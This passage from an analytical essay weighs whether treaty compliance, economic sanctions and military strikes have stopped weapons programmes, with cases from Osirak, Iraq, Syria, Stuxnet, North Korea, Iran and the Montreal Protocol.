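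Deterrence is more useful against the first-strike danger that Bostrom describes among states, because that danger comes from ordinary motives and changing the likely consequences can change the decision. But fear of a rival's attack can raise B so far that no available penalty is large enough to deter a strike.

### Do treaties need penalties?

Some legal scholars think this focus on punishment is misplaced. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that governments generally tend to keep their treaties. No government has to sign a treaty it dislikes, and negotiation, which may take years, adapts the text to the parties' interests. Officials then follow the rules partly from a sense of legal obligation and partly from routine, because weighing the pros and cons again each time would take effort.

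Chayes and Chayes offer this as a working assumption and concede that nobody can measure compliance in general. It is unclear, for instance, how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey and Jordan against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

Chayes and Chayes argue that few governments that break treaties do so in deliberate defiance. The text may be vague, the government may lack the means to carry it out, or the required changes may take years. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise to collect the data, and sanctions would not have supplied it. Chayes and Chayes favour technical and financial help, better ways of settling disputes, and openness about what each party is doing.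 In a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, Chayes and Chayes add that likely discovery can deter by itself because it reduces the benefit of cheating (B in the calculation above).

Downs and colleagues agree that compliance is generally high and penalties are rare, but they attribute this to governments mostly choosing to make treaties that ask little of them and so need little enforcement. They define a treaty's depth as the difference between what it requires and what governments would have done without it.

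To deter cheating, a punishment need not be proportionate to the harm done, but the cheat must lose at least as much from it as it would gain by cheating. In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to reduce them. Each benefits from the agreement but would do better for a time by cheating, and the temptation grows faster than the benefit as the cuts deepen. If one cheats, the other abandons the agreement for a set number of periods. A 5 per cent cut requires the threat of a breakdown lasting two periods, and even the threat of a permanent breakdown cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

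SALT II, an American-Soviet agreement signed in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, which was close to what both sides already planned. Compliance with such a treaty is weak evidence that governments would comply with one that required real sacrifices.

Oil tankers provide a better test because the rules changed over time. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Port officials could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Tanker owners installed the tanks even though they were expensive and took up cargo space, and compliance became almost perfect. Missing tanks are much easier to detect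 than a discharge far out at sea, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

Downs and colleagues have more trouble explaining the end of the Cold War, when treaties cut nuclear and conventional forces deeply without any provision for penalties. They reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so the cuts may have demanded less than they seemed to. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can reclassify any demanding treaty that holds without penalties as an undemanding one. Downs and colleagues also concede that new ideas, technologies and prices have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

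The Montreal Protocol offers mixed evidence for both sides. Downs and colleagues judged it shallow because companies were already reducing the chemicals it covered. Governments later tightened it and phased out almost all of these chemicals, using both aid to poorer members and trade restrictions against non-members. Chayes and Chayes's explanations fit other environmental treaties poorly. For example, the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution was clearly worded and gave governments enough time, and governments with more political capacity complied no better than others.

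Chayes and Chayes accept that some treaties need pressure to work, but they think some violations can be tolerated, much as police ignore motorway drivers who are ten miles an hour over the limit. When a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the 1972 treaty on missile defence, the United States protested for years but stayed in the treaty because one radar did not upset the military balance. The Soviet government eventually agreed to remove the radar. The United States responded more harshly to suspected nuclear weapons programmes. In the 1970s, American pressure ended plans in South Korea and Taiwan for plants that could have extracted plutonium.

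A code on dangerous technology can allow little of that patience if a single violation could kill millions of people. Technical help may be enough for governments that want to comply but lack the means. But such help gives a government that badly wants the technology no reason to give it up. For that government, the code depends on penalties, denial and a believable promise of safety in return.

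## Have economic sanctions stopped weapons programmes?

Economic sanctions have a poor record of stopping governments already committed to building a forbidden weapon. The threat of sanctions seems to have worked better, because it persuaded some governments with a lot to lose not to start a weapons programme.

### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007). It covers 174 cases, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to threats against Ecuador after a coup in 2000. Some cases had more than one aim or phase, so the total is 204 episodes. Sanctions were at least partly successful in 70 of them, or 34 per cent.

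Hufbauer and colleagues gave each episode two marks from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender (the country imposing sanctions) got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two marks and counted a score of 9 or more as a success, so an episode needed at least 3 on both. A success could therefore mean that sanctions made a modest contribution to a goal the sender only partly achieved. Hufbauer later called these "tolerant standards" in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*.

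The success rate depended on what the sender wanted:

| Sender's aim | Episodes | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change, such as freeing a prisoner | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Change of regime, or democracy | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Ending a minor military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Weakening the target's military | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 10 | 30% |

Most attempts to stop nuclear programmes count as efforts to weaken the target's military. That category also includes sanctions from both world wars, so its 31 per cent success rate is a poor guide to weapons sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues credit sanctions with helping to turn South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq and Libya away from nuclear weapons, but judge that they failed to stop India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran. Four successes in eight is better than the average, but eight cases are too few to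 give a reliable rate.

The political scientist Robert Pape thought the whole count far too generous. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) rechecked an earlier edition, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted a success only if the target gave way on a significant part of the demands, did so after the sender threatened or imposed sanctions, and had no more credible reason for doing so. Only five of the 40 met these criteria. Force had settled 18 of the others, including the Second World War. In eight the target made no meaningful concession, six were trade disputes, and three were unclear. Pape also removed 30 cases that he thought did not belong on the full list, which left 5 successes in 85 cases, or 6 per cent.

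Three of the five successes concerned matters Pape calls trivial, such as Canada's agreement not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. The only success involving nuclear weapons was South Korea's cancellation of its plutonium plant, and Pape was unsure why South Korea conceded.

The two counts differ so much partly because they measure different things. Pape asked whether sanctions can replace force, while Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions helped, even alongside force. Pape's count is the better guide for a government that intends to rely on sanctions alone, but it may be too strict for judging a code that allows force if sanctions fail.

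Whether sanctions worked in Iraq depends on the definition of success. Pape noted in 1997 that sanctions had cut Iraq's national income by 48 per cent for more than five years and that Saddam Hussein still had not given way. After the 2003 invasion, however, American search teams found that Iraq had not rebuilt its nuclear, chemical or biological arsenals. Hufbauer and colleagues conclude that sanctions had deprived Saddam of the resources to do so. United Nations inspectors also contributed by destroying much of the old arsenal in the 1990s. Sanctions therefore helped keep Iraq from rearming even though they did not make Saddam yield, but they also caused terrible suffering among Iraqi civilians.

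Pape found no statistically significant link between how much economic damage sanctions did and whether they succeeded. He argued that nationalism makes people willing to endure hardship, and that rulers can shift the burden onto groups with little power. Hufbauer and colleagues, using more cases, found that the cost to the target was one of the more reliable predictors of success. Even so, they see at most a weak correlation between economic deprivation and a government's willingness to change course.

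CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), a more recent summary of the research, reports that conventional trade and financial sanctions bring some meaningful change in behaviour about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for most targeted sanctions, such as bans on selling luxury goods. Sanctions designed to spare the general population may therefore be less likely to work.

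### The threats that nobody had to carry out

Like the estimates for American threats, these rates miss governments that backed down in advance. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb. Fifteen depend on trade with the enforcer and quietly drop the idea. Five go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. The recorded success rate is one in five, although the threat and the sanctions restrained 16 of the 20 governments.

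A more believable threat could even make the record look worse. If it deterred three of the remaining five governments, sanctions might fail to stop the two most determined. The recorded success rate would then fall to zero, even though the number of governments building bombs would fall from four to two.

This selection problem may help explain why unilateral American sanctions became less successful. Hufbauer reports that they succeeded in 10 of 19 episodes before 1970 but in only 11 of 54 between 1970 and 2014. Some vulnerable governments may have learned to avoid a confrontation. Targets may also have found other trading partners more easily as the world economy grew.

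Selection effects can't be used to defend every failed policy, because most governments that never built a bomb would not have built one even without threats. To show that threats deter, a researcher has to find governments that probably would have started a programme but held back because they had more to lose.

### Miller's study of nuclear sanctions

The political scientist Nicholas Miller looked for such a pattern. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries acquiring the technology to make material for bombs. These laws made the threat of sanctions more credible by limiting a president's freedom to overlook a violation. If the threat worked, countries that depended on the United States should have become less likely to start programmes, and new programmes should have come mostly from countries with little to lose from American sanctions.

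In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) examined the effect of sanctions on nuclear programmes using global statistics from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions, and detailed studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that after the late 1970s only insulated, inward-looking regimes pursued nuclear weapons. Sanctions had a low recorded success rate because they did not halt these regimes' existing programmes, but the threat of sanctions deterred more dependent countries from starting. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

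Countries that depend on the United States often have its military protection, so they have less need of their own bomb. In the deterrence calculation, dependence may lower the gain, B, as well as raise the penalty, C. Protection may therefore explain some of the restraint credited to the threat of sanctions, but probably not all of it, because South Korea and Taiwan already had American protection when they explored nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

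But in the same years, countries that exported nuclear technology agreed on tighter controls from the mid-1970s, more governments joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Cold War later ended. There were only about a dozen new programmes, too few for statistics to cleanly separate the effect of sanctions from the effects of these other changes. Reviewers of Miller's later book on the subject still found the case for sanctions persuasive. In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Julia MacDonald called his emphasis on American sanctions "convincing and supported by a significant body of evidence".

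### South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan

Miller's theory also allows for sanctions to stop some existing programmes. A dependent government may start one because it underestimates the risk of sanctions, then stop once it recognises that risk. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller found support for this in Taiwan and Pakistan.

South Korea is a simpler example. In the mid-1970s it planned to buy a plant from France that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States warned that the purchase would endanger its wider relationship with South Korea, and Canada delayed the sale of a reactor. South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. Because the threat was enough, South Korea suffered no economic loss and kept both the American alliance and its civilian reactors.

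Taiwan took longer to stop. It promised in 1976 not to extract plutonium, but Pape counts the case as a failure because the work continued. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States with evidence of the programme, and American officials pressed Taiwan to close the reactor that could have supplied the plutonium. Taiwan, which depended on the United States, eventually gave way, but only after the Americans had learned of the cheating.

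The United States did not sustain its sanctions on Pakistan. It cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's work on enriching uranium. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the Americans needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. They resumed large-scale aid in the early 1980s and did not cut it off again until 1990, when the Soviet army had left Afghanistan and Pakistan could already build a bomb.

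Pakistan and India both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, which triggered sanctions under American law. Congress soon revised the law because, as Hufbauer notes, it would have blocked agricultural and other business contracts with both countries. American farmers and companies did not want to lose business over sanctions that came too late to prevent the tests.

### North Korea

North Korea is close to the worst possible target for sanctions. It trades little, mostly with China, and its ruler does not answer to voters. Its leaders also regard nuclear weapons as essential to their survival.

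Offering North Korea benefits worked better for a time. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium reactors in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors that would be harder to use for weapons. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions within days. North Korea held five more tests by 2017, while the Council banned most of the country's main exports and restricted its oil imports.

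The sanctions on North Korea have been poorly enforced. In 2017 the Security Council prohibited countries from letting North Koreans earn income on their territory and ordered them to send existing workers home by 2019. According to a statement by 11 governments in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026), between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were still working abroad, nearly all in China and Russia. They brought in $450 million to $800 million in 2025, and the North Korean government took nearly all their wages. Some made military drones in Russian factories.

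These estimates come from governments including the United States, South Korea and Japan, which all want tighter sanctions. *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), a report by their monitoring group, MSMT, combines government information with public sources. It acknowledges that the group cannot independently verify all the media reports it uses. The wide range, from about 36,000 to 101,000 workers, shows how uncertain the estimate is.

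The group exists because Russia vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel of experts on North Korea in March 2024. Russia has also received North Korean missiles for its war in Ukraine, according to Britain's ambassador to the United Nations. Russia therefore had a reason to help North Korea avoid the sanctions, even though it sits on the Security Council, which imposed them.

In September 2026 a North Korean spokesperson said that no new sanctions would block the country's development (Daily Maverick, *North Korea says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports*, 2026). The next month the foreign ministry said that pressure would not affect the country's position as a nuclear weapons state (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026). A government would probably say this even if sanctions were hurting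 it, but two decades of weapons development support the claim.

### Iran

Iran had more to lose because it sold oil around the world. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on its nuclear programme in 2006. Around 2012 the United States threatened secondary sanctions on companies that did business with Iran, and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil. In 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, a relative moderate who had promised to negotiate. Hufbauer thinks economic misery contributed to Rouhani's election, but in 2014 he still scored the sanctions as "a marginal failure" because Iran had not given up its nuclear ambitions.

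A year later Iran signed a deal with the United States, five other powers and the European Union. It agreed to cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds, to keep only a small stock of low-enriched uranium, and to admit inspectors to its nuclear sites. In return, the other parties lifted many of their sanctions. The United States had also dropped an earlier demand that Iran stop all uranium enrichment. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

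The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. President Trump objected that some of its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. His administration then issued twelve demands covering all these subjects. Iran's economy shrank, but from 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits one after another. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent associated with weapons.

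Sanctions did serious damage to Iran's economy both before 2015 and after 2018, but only the earlier round led to a deal. The broader coalition behind the earlier sanctions may partly explain the difference. Iran could also end those sanctions by accepting limits on one programme, whereas after 2018 it faced many demands from a government that had just abandoned an agreement Iran was keeping. Like Pauly, Miller (2019) advises against making sanctions relief depend on resolving other disputes, and adds that relief should be prompt and meaningful.

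The 2015 deal included an unusual mechanism, known as snapback, for restoring United Nations sanctions. Any participant could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance", and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran with their own vetoes. France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, as described in the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*.

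Snapback formally restored the sanctions, but it could not make other governments apply them. Russia and China argue that the three European countries had no right to use the mechanism and that the sanctions ended permanently in October 2025. In September 2026 they vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that would have monitored violations, although 11 of the 15 Council members voted for it, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). The Council's committee on Iran sanctions could not work either, because members had not agreed on who should lead it.

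A week before the veto, the IAEA had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). At the agency's last count, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to *ΟΗΑ*, a Greek news report by Enikos. Inspectors had not been able to verify the stock since Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

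The United States and Iran tried another bargain in June 2026, during a new war. WPLG's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) describes a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said fighting resumed 15 days after the ceasefire.

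By late November the talks had stalled, and each government had little reason to trust the other's assurances. The United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its uranium stock and stop enriching, according to Republic World's *'Risk of Renewed Conflict'*. Araghchi asked what the point of an agreement would be if someone broke it two months later. Iran also refused to send its uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

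### The Montreal Protocol

The strongest case for including penalties in a technology agreement comes from environmental policy. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited ozone-damaging chemicals, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. Members agreed to restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that without this rule, companies could have moved their factories to non-member countries and sold to everyone else. Non-members that could show they were meeting the limits could keep trading, so the penalty depended on a country's conduct.

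Poorer countries also got extra time to comply, and in 1990 members created a fund to pay for their new equipment and technical advice. Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* describes the trade ban as the treaty's "stick" and lists the financial aid among the benefits of joining. Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* notes that poorer members, like rich ones, still had binding and measurable commitments with deadlines.

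A simple example shows how the trade ban and the payments worked together. Suppose using CFCs freely is worth 10 to a country, and losing all its foreign trade in them would cost it 30. If members account for a tenth of that trade, staying out costs the country only 3, so it stays out. Once they account for more than a third, joining is the better choice. A payment of 4 towards new equipment lowers that threshold to a fifth. Each country that joins also raises the cost of staying out for the rest, and once almost everyone has joined, few countries are left to penalise.

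Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. When Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production, other members restricted its CFC exports and tied financial help to a timetable. Russia closed its last CFC plants in 2000. Smuggling still flourished in the 1990s, and in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Air measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

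Weapons are much harder to control than CFCs. A few large chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and some of them expected to profit from selling substitutes. Large-scale cheating left traces in the atmosphere that anyone with the right instruments could measure. Most importantly, a country did not become less safe by giving up CFCs while its neighbour kept them. When countries disarm, each one that gives up its weapons may make keeping them more valuable to a country that cheats. The trade penalty for CFCs took away much of the profit from breaking the rules, but no trade ban removes the security a government believes it gets from a bomb.

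### What the successes have in common

Pressure has worked best on countries that had close ties with the enforcer and wanted to keep them. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded in 46 per cent of episodes where relations had been cordial, but in only 19 per cent where the two sides had been antagonists. Seven of the nine successes against antagonists also involved military force or the threat of it. Sanctions also succeeded more often against democracies (47 per cent) than against autocracies (28 per cent).

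Early pressure helps as well. South Korea gave way before it had bought its plant. Hufbauer and colleagues conclude that sanctions lose their coercive effect once national leaders have made a nuclear weapon an overriding goal. Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.5, although this is partly because senders lift sanctions that work and keep those that don't.

The governments that gave way also had something to gain by complying. South Korea kept its alliance, Iran got relief from sanctions in 2015, and poorer members of the Montreal Protocol received money for new equipment.

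A hostile government that trades little with the enforcers and already has a programme under way offers none of these advantages. Sanctions against such a government can realistically only delay the programme. Hufbauer and colleagues believe that cutting off key components, such as centrifuges and triggering mechanisms, delayed the Indian, Pakistani, North Korean and Iranian programmes by years. The delay is valuable if something else changes in the meantime, such as the government or its reasons for wanting the weapon.

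## Has military force stopped weapons programmes?

An air strike can destroy a weapons plant in one night, while sanctions would only have cut off its supply of parts. But a strike seldom destroys a government's ability to restart the programme. Some governments never rebuilt after an attack, while others built more at hidden sites.

### The record since 1941

After Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps tried to list every attack on a nuclear programme since 1941. They counted uses of force against facilities tied to a weapons programme that were meant to delay the bomb. They also recorded known cases in which a government seriously considered an attack but held back. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that states have attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without the bomb more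 than a dozen times. Most of these attacks came during wars already under way. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) lists only two known peacetime attacks, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps's 2010 statistical study of the years 1941 to 2000, found that a history of violent conflict between two countries is the best sign that one may bomb the other's nuclear sites. Attackers also tend to choose autocracies, and fear of retaliation or international condemnation does not seem to deter them. Another team reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for past conflict. This confirms the calculation, but not the judgement about which episodes count as serious consideration of an attack.

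In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an Israeli attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, because the two countries had never fought each other directly. Israel and Iran exchanged missile fire in 2024, and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites the next year, which fits well with the theory that direct conflict makes such attacks more likely. This pattern is a problem for a global code because military enforcement falls on the enforcers' enemies, while a friendly government that breaks the same rule has much less to fear.

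The effect of attacks is harder to establish because so much else happens during a war. In 1943 and 1944 the Allies repeatedly attacked a plant in Norway that supplied Germany with heavy water, a material for reactors. Saboteurs then sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water, and 14 Norwegians on board died. But Germany was far from building a bomb, and its defeat would have ended the programme anyway.

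Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that some attacks hindered the target's efforts. They found it helped that the target had put its important equipment in one place and the attacker knew where. It also helped that the target depended on foreign suppliers, who sometimes refused to supply it again after a strike had drawn attention to the programme. A country with its own engineers and several hidden sites can recover much faster.

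### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had sold to Iraq. The reactor was not yet running, but Israel's government feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. France declined to rebuild the reactor, and Iraq never obtained another.

Many American officials later regarded the raid as a success. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier. On this view, without the raid Iraq would have had plutonium, and perhaps a bomb, by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

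The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer studied Iraqi sources that became available after Saddam Hussein's fall. She found that before Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq had scientists who were interested in weapons and a leader who wanted the option, but no organised programme to build a bomb. After the raid, Saddam ordered a secret one. The work moved from plutonium to enriched uranium, which did not require a large reactor that could be spotted from the air. By one widely repeated estimate, the nuclear workforce grew from about 400 people to 7,000 during the 1980s. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, attacks can drive a programme underground and give the outside world a false sense of security.

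Amos Yadlin, who flew in Israel's raid on Iraq's nuclear programme and later ran Israeli military intelligence, has claimed that the programme was "never fully resumed" afterwards. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* replies that he skips over the 1980s, when Iraq's effort grew. The evidence clearly contradicts him on that point.

It is hard to know what Saddam Hussein would have done with the Osirak reactor if Israel had not bombed it in 1981. The reactor was subject to international inspection and French technicians worked there, so Iraq could not easily have diverted plutonium without someone noticing, but Saddam could have expelled them all once he was ready. The war with Iran, which began in 1980, also gave him a reason to want a bomb whatever Israel did. Braut-Hegghammer calls the raid's effects mixed, because it delayed the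 plutonium route but pushed Iraq towards uranium enrichment, which was slower and more difficult. Iraq was nonetheless close to being able to build a weapon ten years later, and it took a war and years of inspections to end the enrichment programme.

### Inspectors and bombs in Iraq

When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors eventually found more than twenty. Coalition aircraft flew over Iraq almost unopposed for six weeks and missed much of the programme because planners did not know it was there. The whole air campaign killed roughly 3,000 Iraqi civilians by common estimates, few of them at nuclear sites.

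The ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and let inspectors destroy them. Iraqi officials cheated from the start. In June 1991 soldiers fired warning shots at inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. But the inspectors kept returning, backed by sanctions and the threat of more bombing. By early 1994 they had removed all the weapons-usable nuclear material they knew of. They also oversaw the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and, in 1996, a factory that had made anthrax.

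The inspectors did far more to disarm Iraq than the bombing, although Iraq would hardly have let them in if it had not just lost a war. In this case, force helped most by giving Saddam a reason to tolerate inspection.

That arrangement broke down in 1998, when Iraq stopped cooperating. The inspectors left in December, and the United States and Britain bombed about 100 targets over four days to weaken Iraq's weapons programmes and its military. Iraq reported civilian deaths, but no reliable count exists. Saddam did not readmit inspectors until November 2002. He had not rebuilt his arsenals, but outsiders could not know that, which made it easier to argue for the invasion of 2003. Bombing and sanctions may each have discouraged Saddam from rearming, but the four years without inspectors make it difficult to separate their effects.

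### The Syrian reactor

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was secretly building a reactor with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert. Its design suited plutonium production. Israel asked the United States to bomb the reactor. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but much less sure that Syria had a weapons programme, partly because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush declined, and Israeli jets destroyed the reactor that September.

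Israel said nothing publicly about the raid for more than ten years, which spared President Bashar al-Assad the embarrassment of having to respond. Syria bulldozed the site and denied that there had been a reactor. Nobody confirmed press reports of North Korean deaths, and there were no known civilian casualties nearby.

Israel's 2007 strike on the reactor Syria was building is the most successful on record. Syria had put years of work into a single building, depended on a foreign supplier and, as far as anyone knows, never tried again. Civil war broke out in 2011, and the Islamic State, a jihadist army, later captured the area around the site, where a working reactor would have been a serious danger. But the war also left Assad without the money or security to rebuild, so the strike may have been less decisive than it looks.

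### Stuxnet

Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz was a larger and better-defended target. The first serious attack on it used Stuxnet, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that security researchers identified in 2010. American and Israeli agencies are widely believed to have written it, though neither government has admitted this.

The worm searched for the industrial controllers that ran Iran's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. It recorded normal readings, then showed them on operators' screens while it briefly drove the machines far above their usual speed and, weeks later, slowed them almost to a stop. The strain could break the rotors, and the engineers had no obvious reason to suspect sabotage.

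Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around that time, but its total output of enriched uranium kept rising. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to two years. No one is known to have died. The worm escaped from Natanz and infected about 100,000 computers, mostly in Iran, but did little harm to those not running centrifuges. Sabotage of this kind kills few people, but it works best while the target does not know about it.

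### Syria's chemical weapons

Strikes on nuclear programmes are usually meant both to enforce a rule and to protect the attacker, which fears that it may be the bomb's first victim. The threats against Syria over chemical weapons came closer to enforcing a moral norm. None of the governments that threatened Assad expected him to use chemical weapons on its own cities. They objected to chemical weapons as a method of killing, even though these caused only a small fraction of the deaths in Syria's civil war.

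In August 2012 President Barack Obama called the use of chemical weapons a red line. On 21 August 2013, Syrian government forces fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. The American government put the dead at 1,429, while other counts were in the hundreds. Obama prepared to bomb Syria. The British parliament voted against taking part, and he decided to ask Congress for approval, which he seemed unlikely to get.

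Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and later declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried the last of the declared stock out of the country in June 2014, and specialists destroyed the most dangerous chemicals at sea on an American vessel.

The American threat against Assad removed more dangerous material than any strike on nuclear facilities has, and it did so without any bombing. It had several of the features that Pauly recommends. The United States tied one penalty to one demand, so Assad could comply and still stay in power and continue the war. Russia, his protector, was a party to the deal, which made it easier for him to believe that giving up the weapons would spare him the attack. That assurance created a moral problem, since his army went on killing civilians with conventional bombs.

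Assad had not given up all his chemical weapons. From 2014 his forces dropped barrels of chlorine on rebel-held towns. Chlorine has so many civilian uses that a government need not declare it, but using it as a weapon is illegal. On 4 April 2017 a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin, which Syria was supposed to have surrendered, on the town of Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people. Three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base the aircraft had come from. Syrian state media reported nine civilian deaths.

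The punishment deterred chemical attacks only briefly. In April 2018 chlorine killed 43 people in the town of Douma, according to investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty. The United States, Britain and France responded by firing about 100 missiles at three sites linked to chemical weapons, with no confirmed civilian deaths. Chemical attacks became rare afterwards, though the United States accused Assad of using chlorine again in 2019. By then he had retaken most of the rebel towns around Damascus and had less use for such weapons.

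United Nations investigators blamed the Syrian government for more than 30 chemical attacks during the war. Two of them led to missile strikes, which destroyed some of Assad's aircraft and buildings. If every attack is treated alike, the chance of punishment was about 6 per cent. Both the chance of punishment (r) and the damage it did (C) were small, so it isn't surprising that he kept using chemical weapons. The threat in 2013 was much larger, because nobody in Damascus could be sure how far an American bombing campaign would go.

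Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and within days Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites so that nobody could seize the weapons. The new government invited OPCW inspectors, who arrived in March 2025 with a list of more than 100 places where the old government might have made or stored chemical weapons. Assad had declared about two dozen. Inspectors had complained for years that his declaration was incomplete, and had found traces of nerve agents that it did not mention. The new government has given them access to sites, documents and former staff that the earlier threats and missile strikes never secured.

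### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. American aircraft hit the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. President Donald Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. American military intelligence initially assessed that they had delayed it by "a few months", according to MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025).

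The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be working, and the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, estimated that they knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, later told Congress in writing that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability (NDTV, *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*).

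Yet *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, cites sources saying that American agencies lengthened their estimate of the time Iran would need to build a bomb by only about half a year, from 3–6 months before the strikes to 9–12 months. The two findings are compatible because Iran probably still has most of the uranium it had already enriched. Raising natural uranium to 60 per cent takes far more work than going from 60 to 90 per cent, which a small hidden plant might manage. The estimate also assumes that Iran decides to build a bomb, and Iran denies wanting one.

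HRANA, an Iranian human-rights group based in the United States, counted 1,190 people killed in Iran during the twelve days of fighting. It identified 436 of them as civilians and could not classify another 319. Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel.

### The missing uranium

Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, and the IAEA and Western governments believe most of it survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Diplomats think much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan.

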